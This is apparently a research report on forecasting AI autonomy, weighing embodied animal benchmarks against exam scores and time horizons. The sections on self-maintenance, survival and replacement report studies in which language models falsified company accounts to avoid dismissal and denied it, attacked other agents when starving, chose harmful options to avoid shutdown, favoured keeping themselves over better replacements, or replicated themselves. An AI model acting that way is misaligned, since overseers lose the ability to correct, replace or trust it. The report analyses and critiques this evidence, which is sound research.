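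The virtual rodent is a similar project for a mammal. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained a network to move a simulated rat body with 38 controllable joints. The network learned from 847 five-second recordings of real rats doing things such as walking, rearing and grooming. It could then imitate movements it had never encountered, and they ran it on all 607 hours of their recordings.

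Activity inside the network also predicted activity in two movement areas of real rats' brains better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did. This suggests that the network controls a body in something like the way a rat's brain does. A 2025 *Author Correction* fixed a software bug that had excluded many of the recorded neurons, but the findings did not change.

The network controlling the simulated rat receives a description of what the real rat did over the next fifth of a second or less, and works out the forces needed to reproduce it. The simulated rat's position gradually drifts from the real one's, and the researchers reset it when the gap becomes too large. The network never has to decide where to go or why. It reproduces a rat's movements without having a rat's goals, but a forecaster who watched the videos could easily conclude that rat-level agency had been achieved.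 Such videos will probably become more common, since *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) offers an open version of the method that works for several species and doesn't need a large computing cluster.

### Running a fly's body from its brain wiring

In October 2024, a scientific consortium published a complete map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, known as a connectome, covering about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In early 2026, the chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". The company's video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself, and eating.

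The technical account in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest. Each part of the fly has a different origin:

- The wiring comes from the connectome. A published model treats every neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold.
- The body is NeuroMechFly. Its walking controller, which Eon changed only slightly, had already learned to imitate real flies.
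- Eon's engineers set the link between the two by hand. A few neurons that carry signals out of the brain control forward speed, turning, grooming and feeding.

The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Eon acknowledges that the visual part of the brain model is "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

Critics accept most of this account but object to the word "uploaded". The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that walking and grooming are already built into the body model, so the brain model only has to choose among a few behaviors. A three-line script (groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn commands from the brain into leg movements, and Eon's model includes none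 of them. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, replied that there are different levels of uploading. The essay counters that the earlier brain models were also partial uploads by this standard.

A team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington illustrated this objection by connecting a model of a worm's nervous system, with only about 300 neurons, to the body of a virtual fly. The worm wiring stayed fixed while reinforcement learning trained additional networks to connect it to the body, according to a reviewer of *The digital sphinx*. The fly walked, so good walking is very weak evidence that a model contains the right brain. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist who also worked on the virtual fruit fly, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a random network might have done as well as Eon's. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering,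 agreed that Eon's model is not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the fly's real wiring with random wiring. The team kept the fly's wiring fixed but trained the properties of each neuron and the links to the senses and joints. They first trained the network to imitate the controllers from the virtual fruit fly, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The table shows the average error in the fly's direction when it walked at 3 centimetres per second.

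| Network | Walking straight | Turning sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Real fly wiring | 5.6° | 8.3° |
| Shuffled wiring, same number of connections per neuron | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Random wiring | 11.3° | 125.4° |
| Ordinary neural network | 7.2° | 13.9° |

The network with the real wiring also learned faster. This is fairly good evidence that a fly's wiring suits its body. It is compatible with Brunton's result, since the shuffled and ordinary networks could also walk, though less accurately. It also fits Marshall and Barron's view that an insect's brain is efficient because of its structure. But walking and flying on command are a small part of what the wiring does in a real fly.

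A map of the fly's whole nervous system, published in June 2026, shows how much a brain-only model leaves out. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, control of behaviour is spread across many local circuits that work together. The non-profit Carboncopies has called for agreed standards for judging success in brain emulation. Forecasters need agreed standards too, because the argument over the word "uploaded" closely resembles the older one over "insect-level intelligence".

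### Why one animal task gives false alarms

If a regulator in 2019 had treated ant-like homing as a warning of dangerous autonomy, AntBot might have triggered that warning the same year, and Bee-Nav probably would have in 2026. Both would have been false alarms, because neither machine can pursue a goal that its makers did not give it, and neither is a step towards a machine that could.

One option is to test only general-purpose models. This excludes specialised machines such as AntBot, but a language model controlling a drone could still meet the benchmark by using a 42-kilobyte add-on like Bee-Nav's network.

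No single task should count as matching an animal. Animals are impressive because they do many different things, keep doing them when conditions change, and choose what to do next without instructions. A test that requires several tasks at once should produce far fewer false positives.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a narrow machine has a 30 percent chance of passing each of five animal tasks, a dangerously autonomous system has a 90 percent chance, and the results are independent.

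| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarms among narrow machines | Dangerous systems caught |
|---|---|---|
| Passes one chosen task | 30% | 90% |
| Passes at least four of five | 3% | 92% |
| Passes all five | 0.2% | 59% |

Requiring a system to pass four out of five tasks produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer dangerous systems than using a single task. Requiring all five almost eliminates false alarms but misses two in five dangerous systems.

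Real results would not be independent. A developer could use a switch to choose among five narrow programs, much like the three-line script that could replace Eon's brain model, and pass every task without any gain in autonomy. Testers would need situations in which the tasks conflict, such as a forager running low on energy far from home with food in sight and bad weather coming. They could also change the situation partway through without warning. Insects have to handle such conflicts every day, but a switch with fixed rules should do badly in these tests.

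By this combined standard, the machines in this section are far from insect level:

| Machine | What it does | What happens when conditions change | What sets its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntBot | walks out and returns | compass still works under cloud | its programmers |
| Bee-Nav drone | learns its surroundings, flies out and returns | fails half the time in strong wind | its programmers |
| Virtual fruit fly | walks, flies, avoids obstacles | copes with new terrain of a familiar kind | steering commands and rewards |
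| Virtual rodent | imitates most of a rat's movements | drifts and needs resets | a recording of a real rat |
| Eon's fly | walks to food, grooms, eats | no published test | hand-made links to stimuli |

No machine yet matches an insect across its whole life. A fruit fly hatches, feeds and grows as a larva, rebuilds its body, learns which smells lead to food, escapes predators, courts a mate and lays eggs, all without help. Eon's model covers at most a few minutes of this, and the Bee-Nav drone needs a person to charge it.

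Matching a whole insect would not be enough to make a machine dangerous, however. Real flies have breadth, robustness and self-direction, but they cannot plan an attack on a computer network, and neither could a machine with only a fly's abilities. The worry is a machine that combines an insect's ability to keep going on its own with the expert knowledge that language models already have. The animal test is therefore better as an addition to exams than as a replacement, and an alarm based on it should apply mainly to systems that also score highly on exams.

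## Self-maintenance and survival in simulations and machines

Unlike the Bee-Nav drone, an animal has to get its own energy. Self-maintenance means keeping one's own energy, condition and means of operation within workable limits. It is the animal skill closest to what people fear from autonomous AI, because a system that can keep itself running can continue without anyone's agreement.

Research on self-maintenance often fails to distinguish the ability to stay alive from the drive to stay alive, meaning a tendency to sacrifice other goals or harm others to keep going. A robot vacuum cleaner reliably returns to its charger but does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off. A newborn kitten struggles to live but would soon starve on its own. Only the evidence about ability is directly relevant to dangerous autonomy.

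### Keeping several needs in balance

Biologists call the regulation of internal conditions homeostasis. An animal has to control several conditions at once, such as energy, temperature and water, and too much can be as bad as too little. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a formula that a learning agent can use. Each condition has a set point, or ideal level, and the agent's drive is its overall distance from those set points:

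drive = (Σ |set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = drive before an action − drive after it

The sum runs over all the needs. With n = m = 2, drive is ordinary straight-line distance.

A hypothetical robot has a target battery level of 80 percent and a target motor temperature of 40°C, with one percentage point counting as much as one degree. It starts at 40 percent and 70°C, so its drive is √(40² + 30²) = 50. Charging in the sun adds 30 points of battery and heats the motors by 10 degrees. Resting in the shade drains 5 points and cools the motors by 20 degrees.

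| Situation | Action | Battery | Temperature | New drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | charge | 70% | 80°C | 41.2 | +8.8 |
| Start | rest | 35% | 50°C | 46.1 | +3.9 |
| After charging once | charge again | 100% | 90°C | 53.9 | −12.6 |
| After charging once | rest | 65% | 60°C | 25.0 | +16.2 |

The robot does best by charging first and then resting. If its reward were only the energy it collected, it would keep charging until it overheated.

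Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its total deviation from the set points, as long as it weights the near future more than the distant future. Without that weighting, the rewards along any path add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. The robot would earn 50 − 25 = 25 whether it charged and then rested or nearly ran out of power on the way to the same final state.

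Animals also act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received the same signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. A good test of self-maintenance would include similar warning signals and check whether the system prepares.

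An agent with several needs has to divide its time among them. In the grid world of *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), an agent that stays at a rich source of one resource satisfies that need while the others run down. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes simulated agents whose only objective was to regulate their internal states. They learned to move their whole bodies because they had to go and get food.

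### Machines that recharge, eat and repair themselves

In the late 1940s, William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built the first well-known self-recharging robots, two "tortoises" named Elmer and Elsie. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor and two vacuum tubes. With a full battery, a tortoise approached moderate light and turned away from bright light. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive, so the tortoise began to approach the bright lamp in its hutch and went in to recharge. By the formula above, it regulated one need without calculation or learning.

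Engineers in Bristol later worked on how robots could get their own energy. Their EcoBot robots carried microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria digest organic matter and release electrons. EcoBot-II ran on dead flies. In 2010, in an arena built for it, EcoBot-III collected its own food and water and got rid of its waste for about a week. The fuel cells produced so little power that the robots could move only very slowly.

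In 2025, engineers at Columbia University described what they call robot metabolism. Their robots are made of bars that lengthen and shorten, with magnets at the ends. Single bars can crawl, join into flat shapes and fold up into a pyramid with a triangular base. One pyramid picked up a spare bar, used it like a walking stick, and went downhill about two-thirds faster. The work covers growth and repair, which most robotics leaves out, but the bars were still made in a workshop.

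Each of these machines handles one part of self-maintenance and relies on its surroundings for the rest. Yoshida and colleagues cite work that applied homeostatic learning to a real robot, which is closer to how an animal balances its needs. If used as a benchmark, self-recharging would have given a false alarm as early as about 1950, as AntBot's homing would have done later.

### Language models with two needs

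General-purpose models matter more to forecasters. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how they handle homeostasis in a very simple text-only task, with no maze, camera or body. At each step, a language model read its current levels and its last reward, then decided how much to consume. Random changes kept pushing the levels away from their targets. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each played ten trials of 100 steps.

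Both models mostly managed a single need. With two needs, they usually did well at first, then drifted into maximising one, even though overshooting reduced the reward. One model increased its consumption at every step. Sometimes a model stopped correcting the other need altogether, although the two were independent and it could have managed both.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, add that models seldom recovered once this had started, and that it happened long before their context windows were full. They suggest that a model may copy its own recent actions and lose track of the instructions, which would fit the loops in the lockbox and building-block puzzles, where models repeated moves that had already failed. They also suggest that training may leave models with a habit of maximising whenever they are unsure. In a related test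 with two goods, where each extra unit of a good was worth less than the last, an explicit hint to balance them helped a lot but did not prevent every failure.

The paper does not settle whether this is a lack of ability or a fault in the models' goals. For a forecast of autonomy, either counts as a lack of ability, since an agent that loses track of two numbers within 100 steps cannot look after itself for months. But both models are small, cheap models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Repeating the test with current models would cost little, and the number of steps before a model drifts would be a convenient score to track across model generations.

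### Earning a living online

A software agent needs money for computing as an animal needs food. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois et al., 2024) noted that researchers often considered self-sustainability out of reach for digital agents. In 2026, a Japanese team tried to achieve it on the open internet.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two Gemini 3.1 Pro, one GPT-5.4 and one a small open model. Each agent had a long-term memory, tools, and files describing its character and policies, which it could rewrite. It woke on a schedule and had no assigned task. Every call to the model reduced the agent's budget, and an agent counted as dead when its budget ran out.

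A starting balance of $600 ran out before any of the agents earned enough to continue. From May 9 the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 an agent called sami sold a stranger a book of its essays for $5, which equaled eight hours of the allowance. It was the first money any of the agents had earned without an assignment.

Individual incidents are better evidence of the agents' competence than the total is. The agent sami woke every five minutes and used most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. The agent liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents learned from such mistakes. They began to record how much they trusted each contact, and they warned one another about a fraudulent marketplace. They also drew up a protocol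 for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere once the group had agreed that its host was dead.

Masumori and colleagues blame the agents' lack of income partly on the agents and partly on an internet built for people, with phone checks and puzzles designed to keep software out. Humans had to create the accounts and repair failures. The researchers observe that a model that solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding the problems it must solve to keep itself going. This gap matters for forecasting because most tests of AI agents assign the task. Even an agent that covered its own costs would have been far from a self-sufficient AI population.

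The experiment is much weaker evidence of a drive. The team started from software that included the instruction "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April the researchers removed that instruction and told the agents they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Unprompted activity then rose steeply. The researchers also made other changes during the run, and say they cannot separate emergent behaviour from behaviour they had invited. They saw no harmful escalation and no attempt to escape containment, in a set-up where people controlled the money and could stop any agent.

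### What starving agents do

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, an earlier study by two members of the same team, tested directly for a survival drive. Eight models each controlled agents on a 30-by-30 grid in the style of Sugarscape, a classic simulation. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and reproducing used 150. A food source gave 50 units, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but gave no goal.

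The agents looked for food anyway, and travelled further than agents moving at random. With plenty of food, agents run by GPT-4o mini reproduced, and their numbers grew exponentially. Most reproduced as soon as they had enough reserves to do so, while some built up larger reserves first.

In two further tests, agents could die. In the first, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In the second, an agent had instructions to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone, and a warning in its prompt that entering the zone would soon kill it.

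| Model | Attacked when starving (%) | Attacked when told it was a game (%) | Shared when starving (%) | Obeyed despite the poison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
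| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

The researchers conclude that all the models have survival instincts and that larger ones are more aggressive. Their figures support neither claim well. Five of the eight models never attacked, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. If one instinct lay behind both tests, the models that killed to survive should also have avoided the poison. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time and always obeyed the order to cross the poison for the treasure, while GPT-4.1 mini never attacked and mostly refused to cross. Refusing is also ambiguous, because an agent that expects to die on the way may refuse because it thinks it cannot bring back the treasure.

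The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each comes from six trials. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" in the prompt, and in one of six with it. With samples that small, a difference this large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

### Threats of dismissal and replacement

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models manage a company's accounts, with five runs each. The scenario indicated to the model that repeated losses would lead to its dismissal and that nobody might be checking its work. All four models reported the two profitable years correctly. By the third year of losses, three of them invented a profit in four of five runs, and the other did so in two of five. Some also overwrote the original data, and three of the models denied it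 even when the researchers showed them the evidence.

This is serious misconduct, whatever the cause. But the threat of dismissal was present in both good and bad years, so the comparison cannot separate self-preservation from a general tendency to give the board good news. A run with the same losses but no threat of dismissal would separate the two.

The same researchers wrote 1,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must either accept being shut down or do something harmful to avoid it. They asked 20 models for two answers, a "superficial thought" to show the user and an "inner thought" that nobody would see. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 percent of its superficial thoughts and 92.7 percent of its inner thoughts. Claude Opus 4.1 chose it in under 3 percent of each, though it refused to answer about a third of the dilemmas.

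*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tests for self-preservation without asking about motives. A model saw the scores of two AI systems, one in use and one slightly better, and was asked whether to switch. It answered once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. Only the role differed, so a consistent model would make the same recommendation both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the old system when assigned that role, but recommended switching when assigned the role of the replacement.

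The rate was above 40 percent for 13 of 23 models, and ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4 Fast. Models brought up switching costs when they played the system in use, but dismissed those costs when they played its replacement. When the same models judged as outsiders, their verdicts mostly matched those they gave as the replacement, so the distortion came mainly from the role of the system in use.

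A model with a low rate can still judge poorly. In a version with real model names and scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any model, including ones with worse scores. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that safety training has made it too deferential.

Across the 23 models, the self-preservation rate and GPQA scores have a correlation of only about −0.2. The rate could therefore have incremental validity over GPQA scores, but only if it predicts some outcome.

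### The role-play objection

A sceptic can say that the models in these experiments are acting out a scenario the experimenters wrote. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue along these lines in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*. They say that models learn from records of human dealings, including conflict and coercion, and reproduce what people do in situations of extreme imbalance. On this view, a blackmail threat from a model is not evidence of a malign agent. Migliarini and colleagues also mention a critique by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who suggested that conflicting instructions might explain an earlier report of models resisting shutdown.

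The best evidence for the objection comes from Lu and colleagues' own figures. The researchers gave three small models the dilemmas again but asked for a single answer, then added a few sentences about how important the mission was. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option.

| Model | In its "inner thought" (%) | As a single answer (%) | Single answer, with the mission text (%) |
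|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.8 | 8.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0 | 6.3 | 14.1 |

Asking a model for a secret thought seems to suggest that it should have one. For Llama, asking raised the rate elevenfold. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to find out a model's real thoughts.

Other results are harder to explain as obedience to a script. One Qwen model still had a self-preservation rate of 32 percent when instructed to accept replacement, down from 77 percent. Lu and colleagues also found a pattern of activity in the three small models that goes with self-preservation. Harmful choices became rarer when they suppressed this pattern and more common when they strengthened it. The behaviour therefore has an internal cause that engineers can adjust, although that cause might be the model's representation of a character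 who wants to live.

It makes little difference for safety whether a model falsifies accounts because it has a drive or because it is playing an agent with one, since real deployments also give models roles, goals and pressure. The role-playing objection is much more damaging for forecasting, because a rate that shifts by tens of percentage points when one sentence of the prompt changes mostly reflects the prompt.

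### Whether the results carry over

None of these experiments shows that its scores predict behaviour anywhere else. Migliarini and colleagues came closest when they repeated their test with a known security risk as the system in use. The two sets of rates correlated at 0.76, but the comparison covered only six models and used nearly the same questions.

The published figures allow a stricter check, because eight models took both the survival dilemmas and the replacement test:

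| Model | Harmful "inner thoughts" (%) | Self-preservation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 92.7 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 41.3 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.3 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.8 | 41.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 1.3 | 33.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.1 | 51.5 |

The correlation is about −0.1, and it rises only to about zero without the two gpt-oss models, which refused most of the dilemmas. Results on the starvation test also differ from those on the dilemmas. GPT-4.1 never attacked anyone on the grid but chose the harmful option in 63 percent of its inner thoughts. Eight models are too few to rule out a modest link. But if two tests of self-preservation don't predict each other's results, there is little reason to expect either to predict what a model will do when a real company replaces it.

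No one has checked the measures of competence in this way, though it would be fairly easy to do. Researchers could give a dozen current models the two-need test, then give each the same budget and tools on the open internet, and see whether the models that keep the two needs in balance longest also make their money last.

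## Do exam scores or embodied scores track autonomous ability better?

Real incidents of dangerous autonomy are still too few to analyze statistically, so any test of whether exam or embodied scores track it better has to use a proxy for autonomy. The main candidates are the length of software task an agent can finish, the share of freelance jobs it completes acceptably, and how far it gets in copying itself to other computers.

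### Stand-ins for autonomy

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, runs each model on the same tasks several times, and fits a logistic curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the fit, which can be written as:

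chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a hypothetical model with h = 12 hours and b = 1, the curve gives:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
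| 48 hours | 20% |

This model's 80 percent horizon is three hours, and its 99 percent horizon is only seven minutes. An agent would need high reliability to run for months, but METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent can work alone, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The agent's chance of success on a particular 12-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

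Horizons have grown faster than close observers expected. In January 2026, the longest was about five hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

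The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent at the time. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These projects are closer to ordinary work than METR's tasks, but a client still defines each project.

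Replication tests most directly measure the ability people fear. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench found that no model could yet replicate itself from start to finish, though the best one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could do many of the steps. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of 20 when tested on their hardest versions.

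Easier replication tests are poor measures of ability because nearly every model passes them. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), agents already controlled a test cluster and could start extra copies of themselves there. Even a model with 8 billion parameters replicated in 80 to 90 percent of trials. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both succeeded every time, but the Qwen model made more copies than the job needed in every trial, while Sonnet 4 never did. Neither exams nor foraging tests are meant to predict this difference in how models behave once they can replicate.

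### The general factor

Exam scores start with an advantage, because scores on very different AI benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks, and the first alone accounted for most of it. Intelligence researchers call such a dimension a general factor. Ruan and colleagues could also predict the agent scores of models such as GPT-4 from non-agent benchmarks.

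A simple way to picture this is:

score = general ability + ability specific to the test + noise

If autonomy depended only on general ability, the best predictor would be the test whose scores were least affected by noise and by factors specific to that test. That would probably be an exam, since exams have hundreds of questions and don't depend on a robot's camera or gait. An animal task can predict autonomy better than an exam only if some of the specific factors it measures also matter for autonomy.

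*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examines the variation in benchmark scores that the general factor leaves unexplained. The largest remaining pattern separated models that were good at agent tasks from models that were good at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models stood out on the agent side, hence the title. This is a problem for the animal proposal, at least as of 2025, because most embodied tests depend heavily on vision and so would have underrated the models that were unusually good at working on their own in software.

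The split between mathematics and agent work was still there in September 2026. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks it down by subject:

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering only | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 on mathematics. Two months later, Epoch AI tested the next versions of both models on its own staff's work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two roughly tied on the overall index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Fable had led on software in September, so the software scores predicted which model would do better on this work, while the mathematics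 scores pointed to the wrong one. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the general factor leaves out something that matters for real work, and that software tests capture part of it.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) converted nine benchmarks into time horizons, covering science questions and contest mathematics as well as embodied tasks such as controlling a simulated robot arm and driving with Tesla's software. The horizons differed more than a hundredfold. The best models could handle tasks of an hour or more in science, mathematics and coding, but only tasks of about two minutes when they had to operate a computer through its screen, possibly because of poor tools. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software had grown about sixfold in three years, or one doubling every 14 months, while models' horizon in contest mathematics had grown about fiftyfold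 in nine months.

Driving is an embodied skill, and it improved much more slowly than the software horizon. A slow measure can still be a good predictor if it improves before the ability it predicts, but nothing in METR's comparison suggests that driving does. The driving result also came from a dedicated driving system, which could stop improving for years without holding back a language model.

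### Exams that have become too easy

Once all the leading models score above 90 percent on an exam, differences between them are mostly luck. GPQA Diamond, the most demanding subset of GPQA, has 198 questions. A model that can answer 94 percent of questions of this kind will typically land within about 1.7 points of that figure:

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 198) ≈ 0.017

The effect on forecasts follows from a standard formula:

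observed correlation = true correlation × √(real variance / (real variance + noise variance))

Suppose that exam ability and autonomy have a true correlation of 0.9. If models' real scores have a spread of 15 points around an average of 50 percent, noise of about 3.6 points barely matters, and a forecaster would observe a correlation of 0.88. If the real spread shrinks to 1.5 points, with noise of 1.7, the observed correlation falls to about 0.6 because noise obscures the differences between models, even though the exam still measures the same thing.

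A harder exam spreads the models' scores out again for a while. FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, was one of the hardest exams available, but Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on its hardest version. If a new exam separates the models by mathematical ability, as Epoch AI's index did in September, the extra spread may not be related to autonomy.

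Tests of learning by trial and error can saturate just as suddenly. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 struggled with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but Latent.Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on them. A forecaster who had treated these games as the animal-like skill that language models lacked would have seen models go from clear failure to a nearly perfect score in only a few months. CheeseBench may also be close to saturation, since Opus 4.7 already scores above the rodent reference.

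METR's tasks have the same problem. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and the latest models fail few tasks of any length. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. November's update added longer tasks for this reason. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter but affected earlier models less.

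### A rank correlation with six models

Ranks are safer than raw scores for comparing these measures. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no AI benchmark has a scale like a thermometer's, where each degree means the same amount of extra heat. The time horizon has this problem too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

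Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means both measures put the models in the same order, and −1 means opposite orders.

Too few models overlap to show whether the animal test CheeseBench or the exam GPQA Diamond tracks METR's time horizon better. Of the seven proprietary models that Bugaud tested, only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 are on METR's list up to May 2026. Opus 4.6 scores higher on CheeseBench and has the longer time horizon, while GPT-5.2 scores higher on GPQA Diamond. The rank correlation with the time horizon is therefore 1 for CheeseBench and −1 for GPQA Diamond, but these are the only possible values for two models without a tie.

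More models can be compared by using SWE-bench Verified instead of the horizon. In this benchmark, an agent has to fix 500 real problems in open-source software. Most of them would take a skilled person less than an hour, so it measures autonomy less well than the horizon does. The table uses Bugaud's averages and the scores that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their own models, with ranks in brackets.

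| Model | CheeseBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Newest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7 (1) | 94.2 (1) | 87.6 (1) | (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 (2) | 91.3 (3) | 80.8 (2) | (3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1 (3) | 89.9 (4) | 79.6 (4) | (2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6 (4) | 92.4 (2) | 80.0 (3) | (4) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 (5) | 73.0 (5) | 73.3 (5) | (5) |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6 (6) | 66.3 (6) | 54.6 (6) | (6) |

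CheeseBench and SWE-bench disagree only about the order of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which are each one rank apart. That gives Σd² = 1 + 1 = 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. The other pairs work the same way:

| Pair | Σd² | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| CheeseBench and SWE-bench | 2 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench | 2 | 0.94 |
| CheeseBench and GPQA Diamond | 6 | 0.83 |

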